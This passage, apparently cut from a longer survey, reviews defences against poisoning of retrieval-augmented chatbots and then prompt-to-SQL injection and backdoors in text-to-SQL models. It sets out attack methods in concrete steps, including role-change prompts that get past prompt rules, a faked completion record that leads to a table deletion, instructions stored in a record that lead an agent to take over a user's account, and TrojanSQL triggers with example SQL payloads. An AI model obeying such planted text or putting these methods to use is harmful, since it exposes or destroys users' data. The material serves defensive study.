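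$$g_t=\big\lVert\nabla_{e_t}\,\mathrm{Sim}(E_Q(q),E_D(d))\big\rVert_2$$
2. It keeps the tokens with above-average sensitivity, up to a limit of $N=10$.
3. It blanks out these tokens in turn and has BERT, a small model trained to fill in blanks, estimate the probability of the original token.
4. It averages the $M=5$ lowest probabilities to get the passage's P-score. Using only the lowest keeps ordinary words in a planted passage from hiding the strange ones, and averaging five keeps one rare name from condemning an honest passage.
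5. It drops the passage if the P-score is below a threshold $\tau$.

The threshold $\tau$ is a tenth of the average P-score of passages known to be relevant to 1,000 sample questions. On Natural Questions with the DPR retriever, that average was 0.225, so $\tau$ is about 0.02. White-box PoisonedRAG passages averaged 0.0002, so the two groups hardly overlapped. Using random passages instead of relevant ones to set the threshold has little effect on detection.

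GMTP removed at least 96.7% of the retrieved planted passages for each of three attacks, including AdvDecoding, which had often got past the perplexity filter. This held on all three question sets and with two retrievers. A tuned passage can read fairly naturally overall but still contain a few words that are there only because they raise the retriever's score.

GMTP's reported false positive rate was about 5% or less, but it could reduce accuracy on clean data more than that rate suggests. With the Contriever retriever and no attack, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 59.5% on MS-MARCO and from 63.5% to 59.5% on Natural Questions. GMTP ran about 20% faster than the perplexity filter, but it needs the retriever's gradients, so a site that buys its embeddings from an outside service can't use it.

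Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on PoisonedRAG passages with fewer searched tokens, but not on an attack designed against it. With five searched tokens, GMTP still removed 96–99% of the poisoned passages that reached the top ten. With one, it removed only 50–70%, although far fewer passages reached the top ten. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that GMTP may struggle with naturally written falsehoods, which they didn't test. For example, John can write an ordinary job description that mentions home working, and all its words will be easy to predict.

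### FilterRAG: counting words from the question and answer

FilterRAG looks for a property that fluent passages can share with gibberish. PoisonedRAG needs to match the question and support one answer in about 30 words, so words related to both should be unusually dense. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turn this into a score. A small language model first reads the question $q$ with one passage $d$ and produces a tentative answer $a$. The program then computes

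$$\text{Freq-Density}=\frac{\sum_{w\in(q\oplus a)\cap d}\mathrm{Freq}(w,d)}{\mathrm{UniqueWords}(d)}$$

FilterRAG scores a passage by counting how often words from the question or tentative answer, or words of similar meaning, occur in it, and dividing that count by the number of different words in the passage. It discards passages that score 0.2 or more. A passage with ten such occurrences and 25 different words scores 0.4, so FilterRAG discards it. With 80 different words, the passage would score 0.125 and FilterRAG would keep it.

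With Edemacu and colleagues' filter in place and GPT-3.5 writing the answers, black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 94% to 8.2% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 9.0% on MS-MARCO and from 88% to 3.0% on Natural Questions. Accuracy stayed 3 to 8 points below that of a system with no poison. The test was easier than real use, however. Edemacu and colleagues supplied four passages per question, two planted and two clean, and passed two to the model. In practice, a filter doesn't know the mixture in advance, and often there is no poison at all. They don't report a false positive rate.

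Accuracy depends a good deal on the threshold, which was chosen by hand. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, accuracy was 62% at a threshold of 0.1, 84% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.4. A variant called ML-FilterRAG instead trains a classifier on Freq-Density, perplexity and two other features. It was usually somewhat more accurate, but it needs labelled examples of poisoned passages. Both versions must run the small model once for every candidate passage.

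Neither version was tested against an adaptive attack. Judging by the formula, an attacker could easily lower the density by adding harmless words. Kumar and Sahaym counted a median of 36 words in the planted passages of the Natural Questions test, against 81 in ordinary passages, so Freq-Density may partly be measuring length. A help page that repeats a question and answers it in one line could look poisoned for the same reason.

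### TRIS: three checks in a row

TRIS, the defence by Munir and colleagues, combines three kinds of check on the 50 retrieved passages.

Layer 1 embeds the passages again with a different model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. This assumes that legitimate passages outnumber planted ones. When the system retrieved only five passages, the attack still succeeded 85–93% of the time.

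Layer 2 compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage. It drops the passage if the overlap in single words, word pairs or word triples exceeds 0.8, a threshold set by hand.

Layer 3 has a language model answer the question from memory, summarise each passage's claims, and judge whether they conflict with its answer. The layer drops a passage only if the contradiction is strong and nothing suggests a legitimate update. It keeps the passage if the judgement is uncertain or the call fails.

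On Natural Questions, the layers had very different effects on the attack success rate:

| Layers in use | Black-box PoisonedRAG | White-box PoisonedRAG | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | none |
| Layer 1 | 33% | 57% | 13 ms |
| Layer 2 | 4% | about 71% | 8 ms |
| Layers 1 and 2 | 3% | 53% | 12 ms |
| Layers 1 and 3 | 11% | 28% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 28% | 15 s |

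Layer 2 provides nearly all the protection in the black-box column, and it does so by detecting the copied question. Using a different embedding model for Layer 1 than for the retriever did not matter. When Munir and colleagues used the retriever's own model instead, the attack success rate against reworded questions was 33% rather than 32%, a difference well within chance. Running all three layers was slightly worse against the black-box attack than running two, because Layer 3 sometimes removed good passages.

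With Layers 1 and 2, the black-box attack succeeded on 14% of HotpotQA questions and 4% of MS-MARCO questions. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 58%, down from 74% with no attack. Munir and colleagues didn't measure the false positive rate at the scale of a real knowledge base.

An attacker who knows the design can reword the question before putting it in the passage. When this was tested, almost all the planted passages still reached the top 50, and Layer 2 caught practically none. The attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions items with the first two layers. Adding Layer 3 lowered that to 15% but took 16 to 19 seconds per question. The tests don't yet cover attackers who know which embedding model Layer 1 uses or where the thresholds lie.

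Layer 3 depends on information the model learned in training. Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after that training, and it abstained on all ten. It would presumably also abstain on John's claim, which concerns a private matter.

### Detection without labelled attacks

A classifier trained on known attacks may miss new ones. Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, instead tried learning only what normal data looks like. The method has a language model summarise a group of five passages, then measures the summary's embedding, the model's uncertainty while writing it, and the activations (internal numerical states) of the model's last layer.

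The reference values come from ten groups of valid passages for the same question. For embeddings and activations, each value is a distance from the centre of the ten groups. The method then applies Grubbs' test, a standard outlier test, to check whether a new group is abnormal. With ten reference values and the significance level of 0.1 used here, the test flags values more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean.

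Levi tested this method on 100 HotpotQA questions with PoisonedRAG passages, replacing valid passages one by one until more than half the group was poisoned. It flagged 2,010 of 2,496 poisoned groups, or about 81%. Asking for a summary worked as well as asking the attacked question, so a defender doesn't have to guess the target and could screen material before any user asks about it.

The study was preliminary, with no adaptive attack and no measured false positive rate. A group counts as detected if any of the three measures is an outlier, so the method could easily flag more than 10% of harmless groups. It also flags a group without identifying the bad passage, and it first needs ten sets of trusted passages on the subject.

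### Small edits that leave little to detect

Adding more signals doesn't necessarily make a text filter harder to fool. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) includes a screening step for documents entering the knowledge base. An attacker who changed only the formatting of the poisoned documents cut the suspicion score from 0.5 to 0 and got all 500 test documents through that step.

The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines five signals, including suspicious phrases, contradictions within and between documents, and unusual embeddings. The paper reports that the detector can't catch an attacker who replaces a value in an otherwise unchanged document. For example, John could take a genuine posting that offers one day a week at home and change "one" to "five". The text would still be fluent and about as close to Alice's question as before, and it would contain no copied question or instruction. *RAGSentinel*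 (2026) makes the more general point that a filter that judges only the surface of a text relies on exactly what the attacker controls.

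## Detecting poisoning from how the model responds

A one-word edit may escape a text filter, but it has to alter the chatbot's answer to succeed, and a defender can look for that effect. Some detectors record a model's internal numbers while it processes the passages. Other defences have the model answer from each passage separately and compare the answers.

### RevPRAG: the answering model's activations

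A language model computes activations (its internal numbers) for every token in each of its layers. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) found that these numbers differ depending on whether the model is about to answer correctly or give an attacker's answer. Its detector records the activations of the prompt's last token in every layer. By then the model has processed the question and all the passages but has written nothing.

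The classifier learns from two kinds of labelled example. In one, the model received accurate passages and answered correctly. In the other, it received planted passages and gave the attacker's answer. A neural network converts each set of activations into a point, and training uses three examples at a time: an anchor $a$, an example $p$ of the same kind and an example $n$ of the other kind. With $D$ for distance, the training reduces

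$$L=\max\big(D(a,p)-D(a,n)+\text{margin},\,0\big)$$

With a margin of 1, distances of 2 to $p$ and 5 to $n$ give a loss of zero. Distances of 4 and 3 give a loss of 2, so training pulls $p$ closer and pushes $n$ away. To judge a new answer, the program finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label, which takes about two milliseconds.

Across five models and three question sets, RevPRAG detected 97–99.9% of poisoned answers and flagged 0.1–7% of correct ones. In these tests the attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five. When one of the five retrieved passages was planted, RevPRAG detected 97–99% of poisoned answers on HotpotQA and flagged 2–5% of correct ones.

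These rates cover only successful attacks and correct answers. The tests don't show whether RevPRAG would also flag mistakes that models make without being attacked. They also leave out failed attacks, which may explain a much weaker result in a later test. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran RevPRAG on a mixture of successful and failed attacks and measured an AUC of 0.71–0.75. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned example higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. They planted two passages among five, but the number planted is unlikely to explain the weaker result on its own, since RevPRAG detected at least 97% of poisoned answers with two planted passages in its original tests.

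RevPRAG needs access to the answering model's activations. A site that runs an open model can use it, but one that rents a closed model would have to rely on the provider. Tan and colleagues did not test RevPRAG against adaptive attacks.

### D-SCAN: attention on the planted passage

When a language model writes a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes. Ren and colleagues found that planted passages draw an unusually large share of this attention. Their detector, D-SCAN, first computes an attention density for each passage $D_k$ of length $L_k$:

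$$\mathrm{Attn}(D_k)=\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{t}\sum_{j\in D_k}\alpha_{t,j}$$

Here $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the weight that output token $t$ gives to input token $j$. Dividing each density by their total gives the passages' shares $\hat w_k$, and the entropy of the shares measures how evenly the attention is spread:

$$H=-\sum_{k}\hat w_k\log\hat w_k$$

Five passages with equal shares have an entropy of 1.61. If one passage takes 60% and the other four take 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.23. D-SCAN computes such measures for whole passages and single tokens, then feeds them into a linear classifier trained on clean and poisoned examples.

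Ren and colleagues used PoisonedRAG passages and three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. They also asked ordinary language models to judge the retrieved passages directly. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are right.

| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.93, 0.86 | 0.83, 0.78 | 0.91, 0.84 |
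| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.87, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.88, 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked directly | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.79, 0.76 | 0.85, 0.83 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.74, 0.78 |

D-SCAN's best results require the model to answer each question ten times. With one answer per question, as in normal use, D-SCAN had a slightly higher AUC than asking Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but a lower F1 score on all three sets. But asking a model is also unreliable, since two larger Qwen models did worse than the small one and Llama-3.1-8B was barely better than guessing.

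D-SCAN also worked when the planted passages failed to change the answer, though less well than when they succeeded. A site could therefore remove a planted passage before it misleads someone. Checks based on the model's uncertainty would probably miss planted passages, because Ren and colleagues found that models wrote poisoned answers with more confidence than clean ones.

A model's attention can also concentrate on one passage when nothing is poisoned. If Alice asks what one job pays, only one posting contains the answer, and the model should concentrate on it. The questions in these tests needed several passages, so the results provide little evidence of how often D-SCAN would raise a false alarm on questions that need only one.

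An attacker can also try to spread the attention. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) had earlier built a filter on the same principle. It removes passages with unusually high attention scores, and it improved accuracy by up to about 20% over earlier defences. They then designed attacks that kept the planted passage's attention low, and these succeeded up to 35% of the time. Their filter can add up the attention on only the five or ten most-attended tokens in a passage, so making the passage longer does not dilute its score. D-SCAN's density divides by length, so padding might lower it.

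Both methods need the answering model's attention weights, which closed models don't normally provide.

### CEG-RAG: the reranker's activations

A site with a closed answering model may still run its own reranker. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, a detector built on the reranker's activations. For each pair of question and passage, CEG-RAG takes the reranker's final summary, a list of numbers normally used to compute a relevance score.

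The training labels mark whether a retrieved set contains poison, but not which passages are responsible. The classifier uses multiple-instance learning to work out from many such sets which passages indicate poisoning. It can then flag a set and identify the passages that are probably poisoned. The system replaces those with lower-ranked passages and sends the repaired set to the answering model.

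The project's code page, CyberScienceLab's *CEG-RAG*, gives results for PoisonedRAG with five planted passages per question:

| Question set | Poisoned sets detected | Planted passages located | Attack success after repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-MARCO | 98.3% | 97.6% | 11.2% | 50.0% |
| Natural Questions | 95.1% | 94.0% | 6.3% | 41.1% |
| HotpotQA | 85.0% | 88.4% | 16.3% | 14.0% |

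The reported reductions imply that the attack had succeeded on all of these questions before the repair. On HotpotQA, the repaired system gave the attacker's answer to 16% of questions and the right answer to 14%. For the remaining 70% or so, it gave another wrong answer or none. Removing poisoned documents doesn't help much if the lower-ranked documents that replace them lack the facts needed to answer the question.

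CEG-RAG may be responding mainly to the question that PoisonedRAG copies into each passage. Deleting that question, as Kumar and Sahaym did for text filters, would show how much CEG-RAG depends on it. Testing CEG-RAG on the passages that Yang and colleagues tuned to get past a reranker would also be useful.

### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach limits the effect of a planted passage, whether or not anyone detects it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed the RobustRAG defence in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. In its simplest form, the model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system takes a vote among the answers.

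Suppose the system retrieves ten passages. Seven lead the model to answer A, one leads it to answer B, and two give no answer. A leads by six votes. The worst an attacker can do by replacing one passage is to turn a vote for A into a vote for B, which cuts the lead by two. After $m$ replacements, the lead is at least

$$(7-1)-2m=6-2m$$

| Passages replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
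| 0 | 7 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | B |

Two replacements can't change the answer, whatever the new passages contain. In general, $m$ replacements can't change it if A's lead is greater than $2m$. The same bound applies when some passages may already be poisoned. If A's observed lead is six and at most two of the ten passages are planted, the original passages would also have given A.

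More often an attacker adds passages, and each addition pushes out the lowest-ranked one. With $m$ additions, the top $k-m$ legitimate passages always remain, so Xiang and colleagues count only the votes from those passages and require a lead of more than $m$. If the two passages without an answer rank ninth and tenth, two additions leave A ahead seven votes to three.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

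- The attacker controls at most $m$ of the retrieved passages.
- The model processes each passage alone, so a planted passage affects only one vote.
- The model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same passage and question.
- The system can recognise when two answers mean the same thing.

Even then, it only guarantees that the answer won't change. If most of the legitimate passages are wrong, the vote preserves their error.

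The guarantee fails when few passages contain the answer. Suppose one legitimate passage supports A and the other nine give no answer. If an attacker replaces that passage with one supporting B, B wins 1–0. If the attacker adds a passage for B and the legitimate one stays, the vote is tied. Voting also works poorly for Alice's question about which employers allow home working, because each posting names only its own employer. Each true answer might get only one vote, while John could get several by posting the same claim repeatedly.

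Separate answering should, however, stop some of the attacks that are hard for text filters to detect. A claim split over two passages has no effect if the model never processes them together, and a passage that provokes a refusal affects at most one vote.

### From votes to written answers

Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but it can miss agreement between free-text answers such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" because the strings differ. RobustRAG's keyword method extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and keeps the common ones. The model then answers the question again from those keywords, without the passages.

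In Xiang and colleagues' settings for short answers, a keyword made the list if it appeared in at least 20% of the answers other than "I don't know", or in three answers, whichever was fewer. With seven answers for A and one for B, the threshold is 1.6, so a keyword needs two answers. One planted passage can therefore put B on the list beside A, and the model has to choose between them. Because the vote margin no longer determines the result, a program certifies an answer by working out every keyword list the attacker could cause and checking the model's answer to each.

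A second method combines the answers as the model writes them, by adding up the next-token probabilities that the model computes from each passage. Each probability is at most 1, so a planted passage can raise a token's total by no more than that. This method needs the model's token probabilities, while the keyword method needs only its output text.

With one planted passage among ten and Mistral-7B writing the answers, the keyword method had the following results:

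| Question set | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 71% | 38% |
| Natural Questions | 61% | 26% |

A certified accuracy of 38% means that on 38% of questions the answer stays correct whatever the planted passage contains, even if the attacker fully knows the defence. This is a much stronger claim than a low success rate for known attacks. RobustRAG's certified accuracy was zero when five of ten passages were planted. In tests with actual planted facts and instructions, RobustRAG kept the attack success rate at or below 15%. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system.

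Reading passages separately lowers accuracy on questions that need several of them. In *RAGSentinel*'s tests, RobustRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA without an attack was 55–57%, compared with 71–76% for an undefended system. PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 23–34% of questions with one planted passage among ten.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) was designed to lose less information. The system also gets a separate answer from each passage, then uses a second model to find pairs of contradictory answers. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked passages in a tie, and gives those passages to the model together. If John claims that his company is the only one offering home working, any posting from which the model names another such employer should contradict him.

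Their theorem applies when an attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages. The chance of keeping a planted passage then shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided the contradiction detector makes few enough errors. But more passages also require a more accurate detector. With eight legitimate passages, it must wrongly report a contradiction between the answers from two of them less than one time in 16. With 16 legitimate passages, the limit is one in 32.

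### Certifying the passages

Some defences give guarantees about the material that reaches the model, which is a weaker promise than a guarantee about the answer. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form every possible group of $n$ retrieved passages, compute an embedding for each group and choose a group close to more than half of the others. If $\varepsilon$ of the $K$ passages are planted, the method requires most groups to be free of them:

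$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

Ten passages form 45 groups of two. Two planted passages leave 28 clean groups, a majority, but three leave only 21. When most groups are clean, the theorem limits how far the attacker can move the chosen embedding. A small move can still change the answer, so this limit can't replace a vote certificate. In a test on MS-MARCO with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG had 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate.

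RAGSentinel aims to give the model a set of passages with no poison in it. It uses a separate open model, so the site doesn't need access to the answering model's weights. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The separate model processes the question alone, then the question with each passage. The change in its internal numbers is that passage's shift.
2. The program discards dimensions that barely respond, limits unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift. This removes what all the passages share because they concern the same topic.
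3. It finds a central direction with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the shifts is smallest. Unlike an average, this point stays near the majority when a minority are extreme.
4. It scores each passage by its distance from that direction and from its nearest neighbours, then keeps the best-scoring passages, up to half of the set.

The theorem guarantees that the selected half contains no planted passage under three main conditions: fewer than half the retrieved passages are planted, the legitimate ones have similar shifts, and every planted one lies far enough from every legitimate one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly.

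The distance condition is very demanding. Let $D$ be the distance between the average planted shift and the average legitimate shift, and let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two legitimate shifts. When $k'$ of $k$ passages are planted, subtracting the overall average leaves the legitimate group centred at a distance of $k'D/k$ from zero. The theorem requires this to exceed $k\Delta/(k-2k')$, so

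$$D>\frac{k^2}{k'(k-2k')}\,\Delta$$

$D$ must be more than 12.5 times $\Delta$ for one planted passage among ten, and more than eight times $\Delta$ for two or three. A site's operators can't check this either, because they don't know which passages are legitimate. The evidence for RAGSentinel therefore comes mainly from its tests.

Those tests used three small models and three question sets, mostly with one planted passage among ten. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 32–61% to 3–11%. It stayed below 14% with two planted passages, but with four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. Three adaptive attacks raised the success rate only slightly, for example from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. The attacker in these tests knew the method but couldn't query the separate model. That model is a public one by default, so a real attacker might guess which it is and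 tune passages on a copy.

Since RAGSentinel always discards at least half the passages, it can lose useful ones when there is no attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on clean data fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO. With Mistral-7B, it fell by only five points on HotpotQA and did not fall on MS-MARCO.

### The 2025 benchmark and the tests since

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on 5 standard question sets and 10 expanded versions of them. The defences included changes to prompts and retrieval, detectors that remove poisoned entries, and combinations of the two. None of them gave robust protection. The attacks were much less effective on the expanded sets, so success rates on the standard sets may overstate the danger to some real systems. More elaborate systems, including those that retrieve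 repeatedly, hold conversations or act as agents, were still vulnerable.

Later defences have faced a much narrower range of attacks:

| Defence | Attacks | Planted passages | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEG-RAG | PoisonedRAG | Five per question | None reported |
| D-SCAN | PoisonedRAG | Two of five retrieved | None reported |
| RAGSentinel | PoisonedRAG, planted instructions, AdvDecoding | Usually one of ten retrieved | Three, without access to the separate model |

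All three tests included HotpotQA, but even those results aren't comparable. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 16% of questions after CEG-RAG's repair and on 6–11% with RAGSentinel. However, CEG-RAG was tested on questions where the attack had already succeeded, while RAGSentinel was tested on a random sample, where the attack succeeded 51–61% of the time without any defence.

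## How a language model comes to write a harmful query

A poisoned passage can give Alice a false answer, but a harmful SQL query can do more damage because the site runs it. The query may read other people's data or delete a table. A model may write such a query because the user asked for it, because a stored record contained instructions to write it, or because someone trained the model to write it.

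### When the user asks for it

*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, expanded the 2023 job-site study for a 2025 conference. The site ran on LangChain and a PostgreSQL database. GPT-3.5 wrote the queries, and the chatbot's account still had full access to the database. The attacker didn't know the code or the schema and had only a web browser, which they could use to type to the chatbot and fill in the site's forms. Pedro and colleagues ran each attack 20 times at temperature zero, on both an SQL chain and an SQL agent where possible.

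An attacker who did not know the schema could easily get it from the chatbot, because neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex, a similar library, stopped the model from showing users the schema in its prompt. The attacker could ask which tables existed, choose a target query, and reword the request until the chatbot wrote that query.

The table gives the success rates for seven attacks. The "restricted" prompts contained extra rules about what the model must not do.

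| Prompt and route | Attack | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, through the chat | Delete tables | 100% | 100% |
| Unrestricted, through the chat | Change records | 100% | 100% |
| Unrestricted, through the chat | Copy out the `users` table | 100% | 100% |
| Restricted, through the chat | Write despite a ban on writing | 100% | 100% |
| Restricted, through the chat | Read another user's data despite a ban | 100% | 100% |
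| Restricted, through stored text | Manipulate the answer | 100% | 60% |
| Restricted, through stored text | Run several queries to change a record | Not possible | 100% |

The attacks on the unrestricted prompt were direct requests. To copy out the `users` table, the attacker asked for its contents in plain English, and the model wrote a query that listed every column.

LangChain's default prompt instructs the model never to query all the columns of a table, but also to query the columns needed to answer the question, and this question needed all of them. The instruction against querying all the columns is advice on writing efficient SQL and doesn't address who may read the data.

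### Why a rule in the prompt is not an access rule

Pedro and colleagues then added restrictions to the prompt, including an instruction not to allow any statement that modifies the database. A direct request to ignore the instructions and drop the `users` table failed, but it succeeded when the attacker also told the model to act as a database assistant that could run any SQL.

*Words Become SQL*, a follow-up by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), explains how a more elaborate version works. The attacker's message includes a copy of LangChain's form, filled in as if the assistant had already deleted the table and reported success. The message then repeats the request. Language models tend to continue a text consistently, so the model writes the deletion query from the fake record, and this time LangChain runs it.

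Another restriction was that a query should return results only for the user asking the question. The site put the logged-in user's ID into the prompt, so the model had the correct ID. The attacker claimed to be user 2 and asked for user 2's email address. The attack worked in all 20 runs.

In ordinary code, this rule would be hard to break. The program would take the ID from the login session and compare it with the owner of each row, and nothing typed into the chat could change the ID or the comparison. In the prompt, however, the real ID, the rule and the attacker's claim are all text that the model uses to predict the query. The model may even have followed the rule in this attack, but applied it to the wrong user.

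Developers can add stricter rules to the prompt, or examples of requests to refuse, but Pedro and colleagues say they know of no way to make such a prompt provably secure against every input. An access rule has to hold for inputs nobody has tried yet, and testing a prompt against known attacks can't show that it will.

The 100% success rates measure how reliably a finished attack works when repeated, not how easy it is to find. Pedro and colleagues also collected 361 prompts aimed at the job site, and only 75 of them, about one in five, achieved one of the four attacks on restricted prompts. That rate is still high enough to be a concern for a site where attackers can keep trying, though an attacker will probably leave several failed attempts in the logs.

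### When a stored record contains the instruction

John can attack the chatbot without using it. In the answer manipulation attack, he writes in his job description that there are no job postings, imitating the answer field of LangChain's form. When Alice asks about jobs, the model writes a harmless query, and the database returns John's row with the others. The model then answers that there are no jobs.

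The attack worked in all 20 runs on the chain and in 12 of 20 on the agent. In the other eight, the agent either left John's posting out of its answer or listed it with the other jobs. The planted text imitates the form the chain uses, which may explain why the attack worked better there.

The multi-step attack is more serious, because the planted text changes what the model does next. Suppose John wants to take over Alice's account:

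1. Alice asks about jobs, and the agent writes an ordinary query.
2. The database returns rows that include John's text, which tells the agent to replace Alice's email address with his.
3. The agent writes and runs an `UPDATE` statement that makes the change.
4. The agent runs another `SELECT` query and answers Alice's question, so she sees nothing unusual.

John can now ask the site to reset Alice's password and receive the email himself.

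A chain can't reach step 3, because its model writes its only query before it reads John's text. This protection doesn't cover text the model reads before writing the query, such as a schema comment.

Filtering users' questions wouldn't stop the multi-step attack either, since Alice's question is innocent. A log that records only who asked each question would connect the change to her.

### Seven models from 2023

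Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks with seven models from 2023. Five of them (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna) could reliably run both a chain and an agent. Both direct attacks on restricted prompts worked on these five, as did answer manipulation.

The multi-step attack worked fully on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also changed the victim's email address, but then either revealed the attack in the answer or repeated the update endlessly without answering. Pedro and colleagues attributed these failures to difficulty with complex instructions, and found no sign that the models had detected the attack. A model that followed instructions better would presumably have completed it.

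The other two models, Guanaco and Tulu, made too many mistakes to run an agent. The attacks worked on them in a chain wherever the models were stable enough to test.

GPT-4 resisted the attacks best and required the most elaborate prompts. However, the comparison shows only whether each attack could work on each model, not how often it worked.

### Five open-source applications

To find out whether the problem went beyond their test site, Pedro and colleagues installed five open-source applications from GitHub on their own machines. They hired two security analysts, who practised on the job site and then each had up to three hours per application. The table combines the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, except for Dataherald, which worked properly only with GPT-4.

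| Application | Write through the chat | Manipulated answer | Multi-step write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataherald | Blocked by code | Succeeded | Blocked by code |
| Streamlit SQL agent | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded with GPT-4 only |
| Streamlit MRKL agent | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| qabot | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Na2SQL | Succeeded | Succeeded | Impossible, one query per question |

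Dataherald's code blocks any query that writes to the database, so both write attacks were impossible, whatever the analysts got the model to write. They could still manipulate the answers, because that attack only needs the application to read a record. Checking queries in code is one of the four defences that the study proposes.

Na2SQL ran only one query per question, which ruled out the multi-step attack. But it had no protection against writes, so the analysts could change data by asking directly. Some other applications limited the length of query results, which made it harder to fit a multi-step instruction into a record.

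None of the five applications had a rule in its prompt about whose data a user could read, so the analysts couldn't test an attack that bypasses such a rule.

Counting each possible combination of application, model and attack, the analysts succeeded in 22 of 23 cases. Pedro and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to write attack prompts automatically, and gave it up to 40 attempts per case:

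| Model under attack | Analysts | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-4 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

A developer relying on the automated test would have thought GPT-4 fairly safe, but the human analysts succeeded every time. The training set was small, and a better automated attacker would probably narrow the gap. A low success rate in an automated test can therefore reflect a weak attacker rather than a safe model.

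The sample was also small, with only five applications. Two came from the same GitHub repository, and Na2SQL had only 66 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. The results are limited evidence of how common these weaknesses are in commercial products.

### What has changed since the 2023 models

In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro and colleagues reuse these application results and warn against treating GPT-4's resistance as a defence, because it depends on how one model happens to behave and didn't stop a determined attacker. They say public reports of P2SQL attacks destroying customers' databases remain rare. But vulnerability catalogues list flaws in frameworks that run model-written SQL, including supposedly read-only tools that could modify data.

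In 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models against a related attack, in which the attacker gets a model to send web requests from the site's own server. Some models were much more susceptible than others. They conclude that the application's design creates the vulnerability, while the model strongly affects how often an attack succeeds. Their tests didn't involve SQL, so the results can't be used to update the P2SQL success rates.

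The text-to-SQL survey by Dave and colleagues, from November 2026, still lists harmful queries caused by user input and instructions hidden in database records among the main threats. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested data agents, which can encounter such instructions in several other places. A current model may well refuse many of the prompts that worked in 2023, so the old success rates show that the attacks are possible but are weak evidence of how often they would work today.

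### TrojanSQL: training a model to add a payload

The third cause is a backdoor planted in training. In 2022, researchers tested simple ones in text-to-SQL systems built on four open models. The backdoors worked every time and didn't reduce the systems' normal performance.

In *TrojanSQL* (2023), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues made the harmful SQL harder to recognise by fitting it to each question. They took Spider, a public collection of questions paired with correct SQL queries, and poisoned copies of some pairs by adding a trigger to the question and a payload to the query. They then trained models on the clean and poisoned pairs together.

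One payload is a condition that is nearly always true. If Alice is user 5 and asks for her own email address, a backdoored model might write:

```sql
SELECT email FROM users WHERE user_id = 5 OR user_id != 0;
```

This query returns every user's address unless someone has the ID 0. TrojanSQL builds the condition from a column already in the query, because a fixed condition such as `1=1` would be easy to search for. If the column contains text, the payload is a condition that matches any text. The trigger consists of rare letter pairs scattered through the question, with one in a short question and more in a longer one.

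The other payload uses `UNION`, which combines the results of two queries:

```sql
SELECT title FROM job_postings WHERE location = 'London'
UNION SELECT email FROM users;
```

The result mixes job titles with email addresses. Both halves of the combined query must return the same number of columns, so the attacker asks for as many private fields as the original query returns. The trigger is an ordinary phrase at the end of the question that asks for the private data.

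Inserting a payload in the wrong place would often break the query. Zhang and colleagues therefore converted each query into a tree that represents its structure, inserted the payload at a suitable point, and turned the tree back into SQL. They kept only poisoned examples that would run.

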